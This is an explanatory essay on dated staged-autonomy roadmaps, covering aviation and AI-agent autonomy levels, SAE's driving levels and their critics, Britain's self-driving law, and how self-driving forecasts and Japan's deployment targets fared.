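# Dated staged-autonomy roadmaps and the governance of AI agents

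## What a dated staged-autonomy roadmap is

A dated staged-autonomy roadmap is a schedule for handing work over to machines. It sorts systems into levels by how much they do without a person and gives a year or month for each level. Carmakers and aviation bodies have published such schedules for years. AI companies and governments now publish them for AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal by taking its own actions, such as running code, sending email or paying a bill.

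*Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* is an example from aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, published it in February 2020 to set out how it planned to deal with machine learning. Its timeline shows airliners with a single pilot at 2030 and autonomous airliners at 2035. According to a footnote, both dates concern large aircraft and come from the roadmaps of "major players" in the industry. In a separate row, EASA scheduled its own first guidance on machines that assist a crew for 2021, on machines that collaborate with one for 2022, and on more autonomous machines for 2024.

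### Levels, dates and gates

A roadmap of this kind can have three parts, and many have only the first two.

A level scheme sorts systems into ordered categories, called levels, by how much they do without a person. The best-known scheme, from the engineering society SAE, covers driving and has six levels. EASA proposed three levels: assistance, collaboration, and machines that operate without human intervention.

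A date is the year or month that someone attaches to a level. Roadmaps often leave unclear what is supposed to happen then. An entry reading "autonomous airliners, 2035" might mean a first test flight, a first approval or ordinary passenger service, which can be years apart.

A gate is a condition that a system must be shown by evidence to meet before it moves to more autonomy. In EASA's document, applicants should first analyze their system's trustworthiness, covering accountability, robustness, human oversight and four other requirements, and only then would the agency evaluate whether the system is acceptable. A gate has no fixed date, since the evidence may come early, late or never. A date on a roadmap can therefore arrive before the evidence does, so it is worth checking whether the roadmap includes a plan for that case. EASA's timeline gives no such plan in its entries for 2030 and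 2035.

Dates also differ in whether they are forecasts, targets or deadlines. Suppose someone writes that driverless buses will carry passengers in the city centre by 2030. If the writer is a transport analyst, the date is a forecast of what the analyst expects, and the analyst should simply revise it if the buses are still unreliable in 2029. If the writer runs the bus company, the date is a target the company has committed to reach, and unreliable buses in 2029 would leave it to choose between publicly missing the date and running the buses anyway. If the sentence is in a city ordinance, the date is a deadline that a rule requires, and a company with no working buses by then is in breach unless the council grants it more time. Because the wording is the same in each case, readers of a press report may be unable to tell which kind of date it gives.

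In EASA's timeline, the 2030 and 2035 entries are forecasts that the agency took from manufacturers, while the guidance dates are targets for the agency itself. EASA wanted its own deliverables to match the industry's roadmaps as far as possible. This is a sensible way to plan, but it means that errors or salesmanship in the manufacturers' expectations can pass into a regulator's work programme. A date that EASA recorded as a forecast may well have been a target inside the company that supplied it.

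### Where level schemes come from

Engineers numbered degrees of automation long before the current roadmaps, at first without attaching dates. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In a system under development at the MIT laboratory where the report was written, an operator could record the steps for taking a nut off a bolt, then press a button to have the arm repeat them. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Because control of such an arm could change from minute to minute, engineers needed words to describe who had it.

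Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does all the work until handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At level 10 the computer determines whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

A single ladder works tolerably well for a single decision, but most jobs involve several. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and the degree can differ for each. A smoke alarm, for example, senses and analyses without help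 but leaves every decision about the fire to people, so no single number describes it. The paper also warns that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which a ladder of machine functions leaves out.

The US military had meanwhile turned levels of autonomy into development plans. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of independent advisers to the Secretary of Defense recommended that the department "abandon the use of 'levels of autonomy'" and adopt a different framework. Elsewhere the task force asked the department to give up the debate over how to define levels, which the board shortened in briefing slides to abandoning "efforts to define" them.

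The task force had two main reasons. The first was that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each may divide the work between person and computer differently. For example, an aircraft can follow its route alone while a person on the ground interprets every image it sends, so it operates at more than one level at once. The second was that planners had treated Sheridan's levels as steps of increasing difficulty for a programme to complete in order, although he had offered them as a vocabulary for describing the state of an interaction at a given moment. Roadmap milestones then rewarded new computer functions, when the services needed a person and a machine that worked well together. The task force held that this produced brittle designs, with gaps that the services had to fill with extra staff.

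The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine three things about each system instead of assigning it a level of autonomy: which decisions the computer makes at each rank of command, how that division changes during a mission, and what trade-offs the design involves. One trade-off is between performing very well in expected conditions and coping with surprises.

The task force had reviewed many of the department's studies of levels and had watched the services spend time and money on definitions, but it did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that did not. Its concern was also nearly the opposite of a safety regulator's, because it thought the armed services were using too little autonomy. It blamed levels partly for feeding commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines. Even so, the second objection is relevant to every dated roadmap, because a scheme that describes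 an interaction well may be a poor guide to what engineers should build next.

### Autonomy, capability, permission and risk

One problem with levels is that people use them to mean several things at once. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person's involvement or approval. Capability is what the system is able to do, whether or not anyone lets it do so alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a decision that designers can make separately from capability. They describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, which gives it very little capability and a great deal of autonomy. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every step has very little autonomy. Yet most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on tests of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents*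 (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks.

Permission is what an owner or a regulator has authorised. It usually matches the autonomy a system exercises, but not when an agent does something nobody allowed. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers at the oil company ExxonMobil can grade permission and capability on separate scales. A system's capability sets the highest level of autonomy the reviewers can permit. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the permitted level until it is. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, the company should not deploy the system without a redesign. The paper compares this to employment, where someone may be able to do a job and still need a signature.

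Risk is the remaining term, and a simple product helps to keep it apart from the others:

harm rate = exposure × chance of failure per unit × severity × chance that nobody catches it

Exposure is the number of miles, flights, hours or tasks in a given period. Severity is the average loss from a failure that goes uncaught. The figures below are invented and describe two office agents over one month.

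| Agent and level | Tasks | Chance of failure | Severity | Chance nobody catches it | Harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files expense receipts alone; a person reads the log later | 10,000 | 1% | $20 | 50% | $1,000 |
| Pays invoices alone; a person reads the log later | 1,000 | 1% | $5,000 | 50% | $25,000 |
| Pays invoices; a person approves each one | 1,000 | 1% | $5,000 | 10% | $5,000 |
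| Pays invoices; a hurried person approves each one | 10,000 | 1% | $5,000 | 30% | $150,000 |

The agents in the first two rows are at the same level, and one does 25 times as much harm as the other. The third agent has less autonomy than the first and still does five times as much harm. Between the third row and the fourth the level stays put while the harm grows thirtyfold, because the volume of work has risen and the approver has less time for each payment. A level settles who watches the system and when, so at most it fixes the last factor, and the fourth row suggests that it does not always fix even that. (The product also gives an average. A regulator may reasonably treat one disaster in a decade differently from a steady trickle of small losses, even where the averages agree.)

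Some researchers nevertheless hold that risk rises with autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) presents a scale of agents on which risk increases as users have less input and the system controls more of its own operation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers a plausible mechanism, arguing that more autonomy is possible only with less frequent or weaker outside oversight. This raises one factor in the product, the chance that nobody catches a failure. If the other three factors stay the same, the harm rate must rise too, and the arithmetic in the table does not contradict this.

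The disagreement is about whether the other factors stay constant. They might fall if organisations give autonomy first to their most reliable systems, and for their least dangerous tasks. Exposure might equally well rise, since a system that no longer waits for a person can do far more work. Reasoning alone cannot settle which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between uses such as motorway driving and accounting.

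### What dates are for, and the charges against them

Roadmaps have dates because many organisations have to act together. An aircraft maker, its suppliers, the airlines that train pilots and the agency that approves the result all need some idea of when a change is coming, and none of them can wait for certainty. Regulators especially need time to prepare. EASA set up a task force in October 2018 to work out what AI would mean for its staff, procedures and rules, and by early 2020 it had already received the first applications for limited uses of machine learning. Its target date for guidance on more autonomous machines was 2024, eleven years before the industry expected autonomous airliners. The agency also planned to amend the roadmap every year, so each date is an estimate that can be revised as information improves.

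A date such as 2035 also lets others check a claim and, over time, judge the forecaster's record. Without a date, nobody can ever show that "autonomous flight is on its way" was wrong. Checking a dated claim also requires a precise definition of the level of autonomy, including its operating domain and fallback. The operating domain is the conditions of place, weather, speed or permissions in which the system is designed or allowed to act. The fallback is whoever or whatever takes over and brings things to a safe state when the system fails or leaves those conditions. Without these details, a single cargo flight over empty sea on a clear day might count as reaching the level.

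Critics make three objections to dated roadmaps. The first is that the levels do not track real risk. The table above shows that a system's level may not match the harm it causes, but measuring how often this happens with real vehicles and software requires accident records and exposure figures.

The second charge is schedule pressure, the push to declare or deploy a level because its date has come rather than because the evidence supports it. Targets seem the most exposed, since an organisation has staked money or reputation on them, though a deadline that requires adoption could have the same effect. The charge is hard to prove. Many projects run under pressure without harming anyone, so a tight schedule and an accident at the same company do not show that one caused the other. A record of someone weakening or skipping a gate to meet a date would be better evidence.

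The third is that a scheme can hide a capability jump, a large gain between one system and the next that the levels do not reflect or the dates did not predict. Entries spaced five years apart suggest steady progress through every stage, but EASA itself observed that parts of the industry, especially drone makers, were pushing to reach the last stage sooner. A jump can also be hidden when nobody skips a stage. Suppose a company replaces the model inside its invoice agent with a much stronger one and still has a person approve each payment, so the level stays the same. The new model may make fewer mistakes, but the company may also trust it with larger contracts, and the approver may no longer be able to follow its reasoning well enough to notice when it is wrong. A separate grade for capability, like the one Zheng and colleagues use, could show the change if someone repeats the assessment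 whenever the model changes.

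## The SAE driving levels: what they classify and what they leave out

Roadmaps for self-driving vehicles usually take their levels from SAE's J3016, first issued in January 2014. The SAE committee started from a German government institute's 2013 scheme and added a sixth level at the top. It revised J3016 in 2016, 2018 and 2021, the last time jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A further revision began in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN's project entry, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, but the 2021 edition is still current.

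### The driving task, the fallback and the operating domain

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is based on a narrower definition of driving than the everyday one. The "dynamic driving task" is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It excludes choosing a destination or a time to leave.

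SAE treats the fallback as a separate job. Whoever has it must either keep driving or bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, for instance on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. A system may drive well and still be unable to perform the fallback.

The levels follow from who does each job, and from whether the operating domain, which SAE calls the operational design domain, has limits.

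| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
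| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 2 system may hold its lane and its distance for hours without trouble, but the person behind the wheel is still driving, because they must watch the road and be ready to act at any moment. At Level 3 the person may stop watching, but the system must alert them when they need to take over and keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. SAE also expects the person to respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even without an alert. It compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people notice without listening for it.

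At Level 4 the system must handle the fallback every time. A system that usually pulls over by itself but cannot do so on a bridge with no shoulder is still Level 3. In an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, illustrated the same boundary with a driverless vehicle that is stuck behind a double-parked car and calls its control room. The vehicle is Level 3 if someone there steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions that it carries out itself, though a passenger might not notice the difference.

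Level 5 removes the limits on the operating domain. The system must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could, though it may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm.

### Who assigns a level, and to what

An SAE level applies to a driving feature while it is in use. SAE International describes a single car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The same car is at Level 0 when the driver switches everything off. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would therefore be wrong for most of its journeys. The shorthand works only for vehicles that no person is meant to drive, because the feature and the vehicle are then effectively the same.

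The manufacturer decides a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do. According to the committee, no complete set of tests could establish the level from outside. A feature designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even on a prototype that a test driver supervises constantly. Similarly, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still classified as the person ready to take over. This is sensible because if levels depended on behaviour, a feature's level would change with every breakdown and every inattentive driver.

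Under this rule, though, a company whose roadmap promised "Level 4 by 2025" could truthfully announce success with a prototype that had never driven without a test driver. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know the operating domain, whether anyone was on board to intervene, and how far the vehicles had driven. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, treats a developer's stated level and operating domain as "a promise to the public". That seems right, because the developer still has to deliver what it stated.

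### Whether the levels form a ladder

J3016 imposes no requirements. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback is Level 3 rather than Level 4, but SAE International says it should not be called "non-compliant" or "unsafe" for that reason. The committee also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. It describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal" and says they imply no order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment.

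That is hard to reconcile with the table above. With each step up, the system keeps all its existing jobs and gains either another job or a wider domain, so the levels are ordered by how much the system does. Elsewhere in the same document, the committee lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among its improvements on the German scheme. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that this order need not match the order of safety, difficulty or release.

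A higher level can be easier to build than a lower one. The committee gives the example of airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. It explains that what a system does and where it does it are independent, and that it combined them into one scale for simplicity. It therefore wants people to state the operating domain alongside any level from 1 to 4. Headlines and roadmaps often leave the domain out.

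### A slow shuttle and a fast car

The Japanese town of Eiheiji has seven-seat Level 4 golf carts that can drive themselves along a 2-kilometre course at up to 12 km/h, according to The Star's *Autonomous driving remains a distant reality in Japan*. A car that steers and controls its speed on a motorway at 120 km/h while its driver supervises is Level 2.

The harm-rate product from the previous section shows how little those numbers determine. In the table below, a failure is an error that will lead to a crash unless someone steps in. All the figures except the speeds are invented, and the distances are equal to make the other factors easier to compare.

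| Vehicle | Distance per month | Chance of failure per km | Severity | Chance nobody catches it | Harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 shuttle, 12 km/h | 1,000 km | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 100% | $500 |
| Level 2 car, 120 km/h, attentive driver | 1,000 km | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | 1% | $2,000 |
| Level 2 car, 120 km/h, distracted driver | 1,000 km | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | 10% | $20,000 |
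| Level 4 car, 120 km/h | 1,000 km | 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | 100% | $2,000 |

The shuttle does the least harm in the table, even on the assumption that nobody ever catches its errors. This is mostly because it is slow. The car travels 33 metres per second, compared with about three for the shuttle, and carries a hundred times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The gap would be even wider with realistic distances, because a handful of shuttles on a short course cover far less ground than a popular model of car.

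The second and third rows describe the same feature at the same level, but the harm differs tenfold because the driver's attention differs. The last row shows that the Level 4 car, with no driver to catch its errors, must fail a hundred times less often than the Level 2 car to do no more harm than that car does with an attentive driver. A move from Level 2 to Level 4 is therefore a reason to demand much stronger evidence about the failure rate. The level gives no information about speed, severity or distance, so a regulator has to get those from elsewhere.

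### Three lines of criticism

Brad Templeton, who had worked on Google's early self-driving car project, argued in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) that the levels were doing damage. He complained that they define a machine by what the human does, much as people once defined the car as a horseless carriage. He also objected that numbering the levels implies that the technology will progress through them in order, with each stage built on the one before. He thought the levels wrongly present driver assistance and driverless vehicles as degrees of one technology, an idea that suited carmakers whose expertise was in assistance.

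Templeton is right that J3016 sorts features by the human's role, and SAE is open about it. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A court that has to decide who was driving needs this information, but it is of little use to an engineer designing a shuttle that will never have a driver. Templeton's view of progression fits the history. The first vehicle in commercial use was a slow shuttle with no driver controls, which would be Level 4, and Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot came later. SAE's disclaimer about order is also consistent with his view, and he reports that the committee added it partly at his urging. He thought it "not enough", and the remark about step-wise progression suggests that his concern was reasonable.

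The text supports his third complaint less well. SAE International separates "driver support" at Levels 1 and 2 from "automated driving" at Levels 3 to 5, and recommends different names for the two kinds of system. But the levels are numbered continuously, so a reader who sees only the numbers will miss the division.

Templeton wanted SAE to move Levels 0 to 2 into another document and replace the rest with a list of operating domains, such as motorway, fast city streets and slow city streets. The list would put the Eiheiji shuttle and a motorway car in different categories, which would reflect severity better than the levels do. His claim that the levels played a small part in fatal Tesla crashes is much weaker. He gives no evidence that the drivers who died knew of the levels or relied on them, and he puts much of the blame for public confusion on carmakers and others.

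Some social scientists object more broadly that the levels lead people to equate progress with more automation, whether or not a particular town has any use for it, because they measure only how much of the driving a machine does. The levels also leave out questions a transport planner would ask, such as who benefits, who pays and how the streets would have to change.

This is a fair description of J3016, though SAE never recommends Level 5 or calls it better than Level 4. Turning the classification into a plan causes trouble because the top level becomes the goal by default. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, August 2026) asks in its headline what it would take for them "to be a Level 5" and promises to explain why that level "is so hard to achieve". But Waymo may have no reason to pursue Level 5 if a taxi service limited to certain cities proves useful and profitable.

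The scheme also leaves out some technology that matters for safety. SAE excludes automatic emergency braking from the levels because it acts only for a moment and doesn't take over part of the driving on a sustained basis. A car with excellent emergency braking and no other automation is at Level 0. A government that measured its progress in levels would therefore record no progress from putting such brakes in every car, even if they saved many lives.

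Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is mainly concerned with how people use J3016. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he points out that it is not a safety standard and is not presented as one, and argues that a vehicle that only just meets the definition of Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be safe. The text of J3016 supports his argument. SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to stay within their operating domains, but a Level 2 feature designed for motorways may let the driver switch it on in a busy street. J3016 also describes systems that check whether the driver is paying attention as useful at Level 2, but does not require them.

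For talking to the public, Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, proposed five modes based on what a person has to do:

- Assistive: the person drives and the vehicle helps.
- Supervised: the vehicle drives, and the person watches the road and is responsible for safety.
- Automated: the vehicle drives safely by itself, and the person looks after everything else, such as children's seat belts.
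- Autonomous: no person is needed for any of this.
- Road testing: a trained safety driver supervises an immature system.

SAE assigns levels by design intent, so a supervised prototype may share a level with a finished driverless taxi. Koopman's last mode fixes this weakness by separating the two. The modes also specify who is responsible, including for duties outside the driving task. They would not have helped much with the table above, though, because a mode contains no more information about speed or distance than a level does.

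Koopman's reading of Level 3 is also open to dispute. He holds that the user must monitor the vehicle and be ready to take over without notice, so he places Level 3 mostly under "supervised". SAE International states that the user need not supervise. But Koopman is right that notice is not guaranteed, because in the burst tyre case the user must take over without a request from the system. Careful readers of the same definition can therefore disagree about whether a driver may look away from the road.

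Carmakers have invented the term "Level 2+" for features that do more than hold a lane but still need a supervising driver. Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, suggested making the term official for any Level 2 feature that can also turn at junctions or take motorway exits, and regulating such features like Level 3, because drivers stop paying attention when a car handles nearly everything. Two years earlier he had written that no government should put SAE's levels into its safety rules. His later proposal looks like a compromise, since American bills already used the levels and he thought this was the quickest way to bring the riskiest features under those bills.

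### The case for the standard

In her interview with SAE International, Wendling defended J3016 as a convention. It could have been different, she said, but it is comprehensive and consistent, and without it "we couldn't even be having these arguments". Templeton's and Koopman's objections support her point, because both rely on distinctions that J3016 makes precisely, such as the one between watching the road and being ready to take over. A shared vocabulary also lets a regulator in one country understand what a company in another is offering. Eley, King and colleagues (2024) add in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* that successive revisions recorded what the field was learning.

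Wendling also rejected "Level 2-Plus". She argued that a person in the driver's seat is either driving or not, and that a company cannot advertise a car that does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up". She expected lawsuits and competitors to punish any firm that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3. On this view, marketing departments are to blame for the misuse, and the remedy is to read the document. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) complained about "often erroneous" summaries of the levels, which suggests that many people have not read it.

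The defence is weaker when it comes to the general public. Under the committee's guiding principles, J3016 should be useful in law, media and public discourse, although Wendling described it as an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public". Wendling also conceded that SAE's designers had failed to find a correct way to draw the job of watching and responding, which separates Level 2 from Level 3. If SAE's designers could not illustrate that boundary, it is unreasonable to blame car buyers for missing it. SAE can fairly disown invented levels and dishonest advertisements, but it chose the numbers for an audience that included journalists and legislators.

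### Britain's self-driving test

Great Britain chose to regulate self-driving vehicles by a legal test instead of an SAE level. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the test if it was designed with a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A vehicle can pass for some places and circumstances but not others.

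The first condition resembles SAE's design intent and draws a line close to the one between Levels 2 and 3. The second condition has no equivalent in J3016. A manufacturer cannot pass the test just by describing its own feature, because the government has to be satisfied that the feature works. The Act also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, written so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

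Legal responsibility depends on the same test. A company, normally the manufacturer or developer, must answer to the regulator for how an authorised vehicle drives. While the feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. That person still has other duties, such as insurance, and must take over after a proper warning. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Injured people can claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer can then pursue whoever was at fault.

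The design came from a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. They wanted a clear legal line between helping a driver and replacing one. People are bad at passively watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, and the Commissions thought it unfair to hold someone responsible for an error that the system did not require them to watch for. J3016 could not have provided that line by itself, because SAE calls its levels "technical rather than legal" and leaves manufacturers to assign them.

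If the vehicles in the earlier table were in Britain, the shuttle could pass the test for its 2-kilometre course, but the Level 2 car could not pass because its driver has to watch the road. The car would remain legal as driver assistance, with the driver responsible, so the Act's safety standard for self-driving would not apply to the most harmful vehicle in the table. The Act does address one cause of that harm by making it an offence to market driver assistance in a way likely to make people think it is self-driving.

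Most of this was not yet in operation in late 2026. In 2025 the government aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026. The permit route for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) reported in September that the cars, which the British company Wayve runs with Uber, had private hire licences and so needed a human driver by law.

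The statement of safety principles was still a draft that month. It included obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and staying within defined limits, and the industry body ITS UK supported it as a sound basis for regulation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discussed the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in the capital. These include congestion, accessibility and how the vehicles deal with emergency services, all of which can differ greatly between two Level 4 services.

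## Dated promises for self-driving vehicles, 2015 to 2026

During the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies named the years in which self-driving vehicles would go on sale or start carrying passengers. Most of those years have now passed, so the promises can be compared with the results. Governments also named years, and some tied funding to them. A wrong forecast does little harm if nobody relies on it, but it can cause trouble once lawmakers, grant programmes or safety reviewers plan around its date.

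### What companies promised

| Company | Promise | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving cars on sale to Chinese customers | Late 2010s | 2020 | Missed; opened a Level 4 taxi service in 2022 |
| Nissan | Self-driving cars for city streets | 2016 | 2020 | Missed; now plans a driverless service for fiscal 2027 |
| Lyft | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | 2016 | 2021 | Missed; sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021 |
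| Honda | Mass production of Level 3 cars | 2017 | 2020 | Launched a Level 3 car in Japan in March 2021 |
| Ford | Level 4 vehicles in production for ride-hailing | 2017 | 2021 | Missed |
| Ford | Commercial self-driving rides in Austin, Texas | 2021 | 2022 | Missed; gave up full self-driving in October 2022 |

Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues collected the promises by Nissan, Honda and Ford in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, a review of American and worldwide forecasts. Tesla and Cruise also missed dates.

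At Ford, a forecast turned into a target. In 2015 its chief executive predicted that self-driving vehicles would be available in limited areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford. In 2017 Ford and its software partner, Argo AI, were promising their own Level 4 vehicles by 2021. Ford admitted in 2019 that it had overestimated how soon such vehicles would arrive, yet in 2021 it announced a new date for Austin. When it abandoned the work in 2022, it took a $2.7 billion loss. The loss hurt shareholders, but missing a date is safer for other road users than launching an unready vehicle to meet it.

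Several companies ended up with a different product from the one they had promised. Baidu had about 1,000 Level 4 vehicles in service by August 2023, according to METI's *Mobility Digital Transformation(DX) Strategy* (2024), a plan from Japan's economy and transport ministries. These vehicles were taxis and were not for sale. Nissan also moved towards fleets. The Asia Business Daily's *Nissan and Mitsubishi to Launch Autonomous Driving Service in 2027 in Japan* describes a plan for dozens of remotely managed vehicles in at least two cities, growing to about 100 by fiscal 2029.

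### How the forecasts did as a group

Agrawal and colleagues searched four databases for published forecasts and found 2,421 papers and reports. They read 633 in full and found a forecast in 100 of them, but most of the 100 repeated someone else's. Tracing the forecasts back left 43 original sources with 67 timelines. A reader who saw the same few forecasts in dozens of papers could easily have mistaken them for a consensus.

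For company forecasts, they searched news stories and press releases from January 2010 to September 2022. They acknowledge that this search was not exhaustive, because companies had made too many predictions to collect them all.

| Group | Median time to arrival | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and reports, mostly from researchers and government | 6 years | 7.6 years |
| Companies, all forecasts | 4 years | 5.0 years |
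| Companies, private cars | 4.5 years | 5.2 years |
| Companies, taxis and delivery | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |

Agrawal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap: companies have a financial interest in optimism, and outsiders lack current data, so they fall back on the history of products such as smartphones. The review does not test either explanation. The researchers also gathered the two samples differently, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction.

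The review's main finding is that none of the timelines for mass deployment had been met, but this needs qualification. Of the 36 company forecasts it lists, it marks 23 as unrealised by September 2022, and 11 of the remaining 13 were for 2023 or later. The 23 also differ widely. Honda was only months late with a Level 3 car, although it launched the car in Japan and the review concentrates on the United States. Ford's 2015 forecast about limited areas is also marked unrealised, although it seems to have come true when Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

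By March 2026 Waymo was operating in ten large American cities, according to the Digital Agency's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the Japanese government's latest mobility roadmap. The forecasters were therefore off by some years, and many were also wrong about the form driverless vehicles would first take. Twenty of the 36 company forecasts were about cars for private buyers, but the first driverless vehicles were in taxi fleets that operated in limited areas.

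### Whether forecasts moved American law

Agrawal and colleagues also tracked state laws up to July 2022. By then, all but seven states had passed a law or issued an executive order on automated vehicles. Twelve had issued executive orders, mostly to set up task forces and similar committees. Only 19 states had laws on testing, and four had laws that provided funding.

A state without a testing law may still allow testing under its ordinary traffic rules. The review itself describes Google testing its cars in California in 2010, before the state had any law on the subject, which was legal because a safety driver was on board. This casts doubt on the review's conclusion that more than half the states permitted no testing.

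The review presents the forecasts and the laws together but does not test for a link between them. Its best example of early preparation is Michigan, which passed a law requesting recommendations in 2013 and a fuller law three years later. But this does not show that a company's announced date prompted the legislature to act. A proper test would check whether states acted sooner after optimistic announcements, or whether legislators cited the announced years in debates.

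### Japan's roadmap

Japan provides better evidence because its government set the dates and wrote the laws and grant conditions. It updated a public-private roadmap for driving every year from 2014 to 2021, according to a Digital Agency presentation published by the software company FORUM8. Slides from the transport ministry, MLIT, show that Japan legalized Level 3 in April 2020 and Level 4 in April 2023, when a permit system for driverless operation took effect.

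The permit system covers the operating domain, which SAE only asks people to state. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an overview by the law firm City-Yuwa, explains that in Japan the conditions of place, weather and speed are a legal requirement for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

The government's main targets were for local passenger services and, more recently, for vehicles.

| Target | Decided | Due | Position |
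|---|---|---|---|
| Services in more than 40 places | 2021 | 2025 | Missed |
| Driverless services in about 50 places | Cabinet strategy, December 2023 | Fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026 | Missed; ten places at most |
| Driverless services in 100 or more places | Same strategy | Fiscal 2027 | Not yet due |
| 10,000 self-driving service vehicles | Cabinet plan, January 2026 | Fiscal 2030 | Not yet due |

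The wording of the 50 and 100 targets comes from *自動運転の実現に向けた取り組みについて*, by the transport ministry official 林 (Hayashi, 2024). The targets were ambitious from the start, since Fukui prefecture was the only place in Japan with Level 4 vehicles when The Star reported on the plans in October 2023. There were eight such places by June 2025, according to ministry slides published by the transport research institute JTTRI (2025), and MLIT counted nine that November.

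The Digital Agency gives a cumulative total of 12 Level 4 permits by May 2026, but at most ten places, a fifth of the target, had a service running when fiscal 2025 ended in March. The permits cover 11 locations because the city of Shiojiri appears twice on the list. One of the 11 is Osaka, where the service ran only during the 2025 World Expo and had closed by the end of October. Some of the other ten may not have been operating in March either.

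Even the number of places with Level 4 driving depends on what officials count as a start. MLIT listed Kashiwa, near Tokyo, among the places where Level 4 had begun by November 2025, but the Digital Agency says the project received its permit in December and began Level 4 driving in January 2026.

The Osaka bus shows how little a single entry can represent. Only about 2.5 kilometres of its roughly 10.5-kilometre round trip had Level 4 approval, and the bus drove the rest at Level 2 (Osaka Metro, 2026). An attendant was on board throughout, so the service did not yet save the labour of a driver, which is a large part of why Japan wants these vehicles. The service was still the first in Japan to run a full-size bus at Level 4 among ordinary traffic, which was a technical achievement, but it was far from the driverless local transport that the target described.

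Trials were much more common than permits. More than 60 places held them in fiscal 2025, but the Digital Agency acknowledges that most were short or covered a small area. In March 2026 the government chose 13 areas for concentrated support, aiming for commercial Level 4 services by about fiscal 2027. Their operators described similar obstacles. People still had to take over at station forecourts, on right turns across oncoming traffic, and around parked cars and bicycles. Mobile coverage was too weak in places for remote monitoring, and the vehicles cost more to run than ordinary buses.

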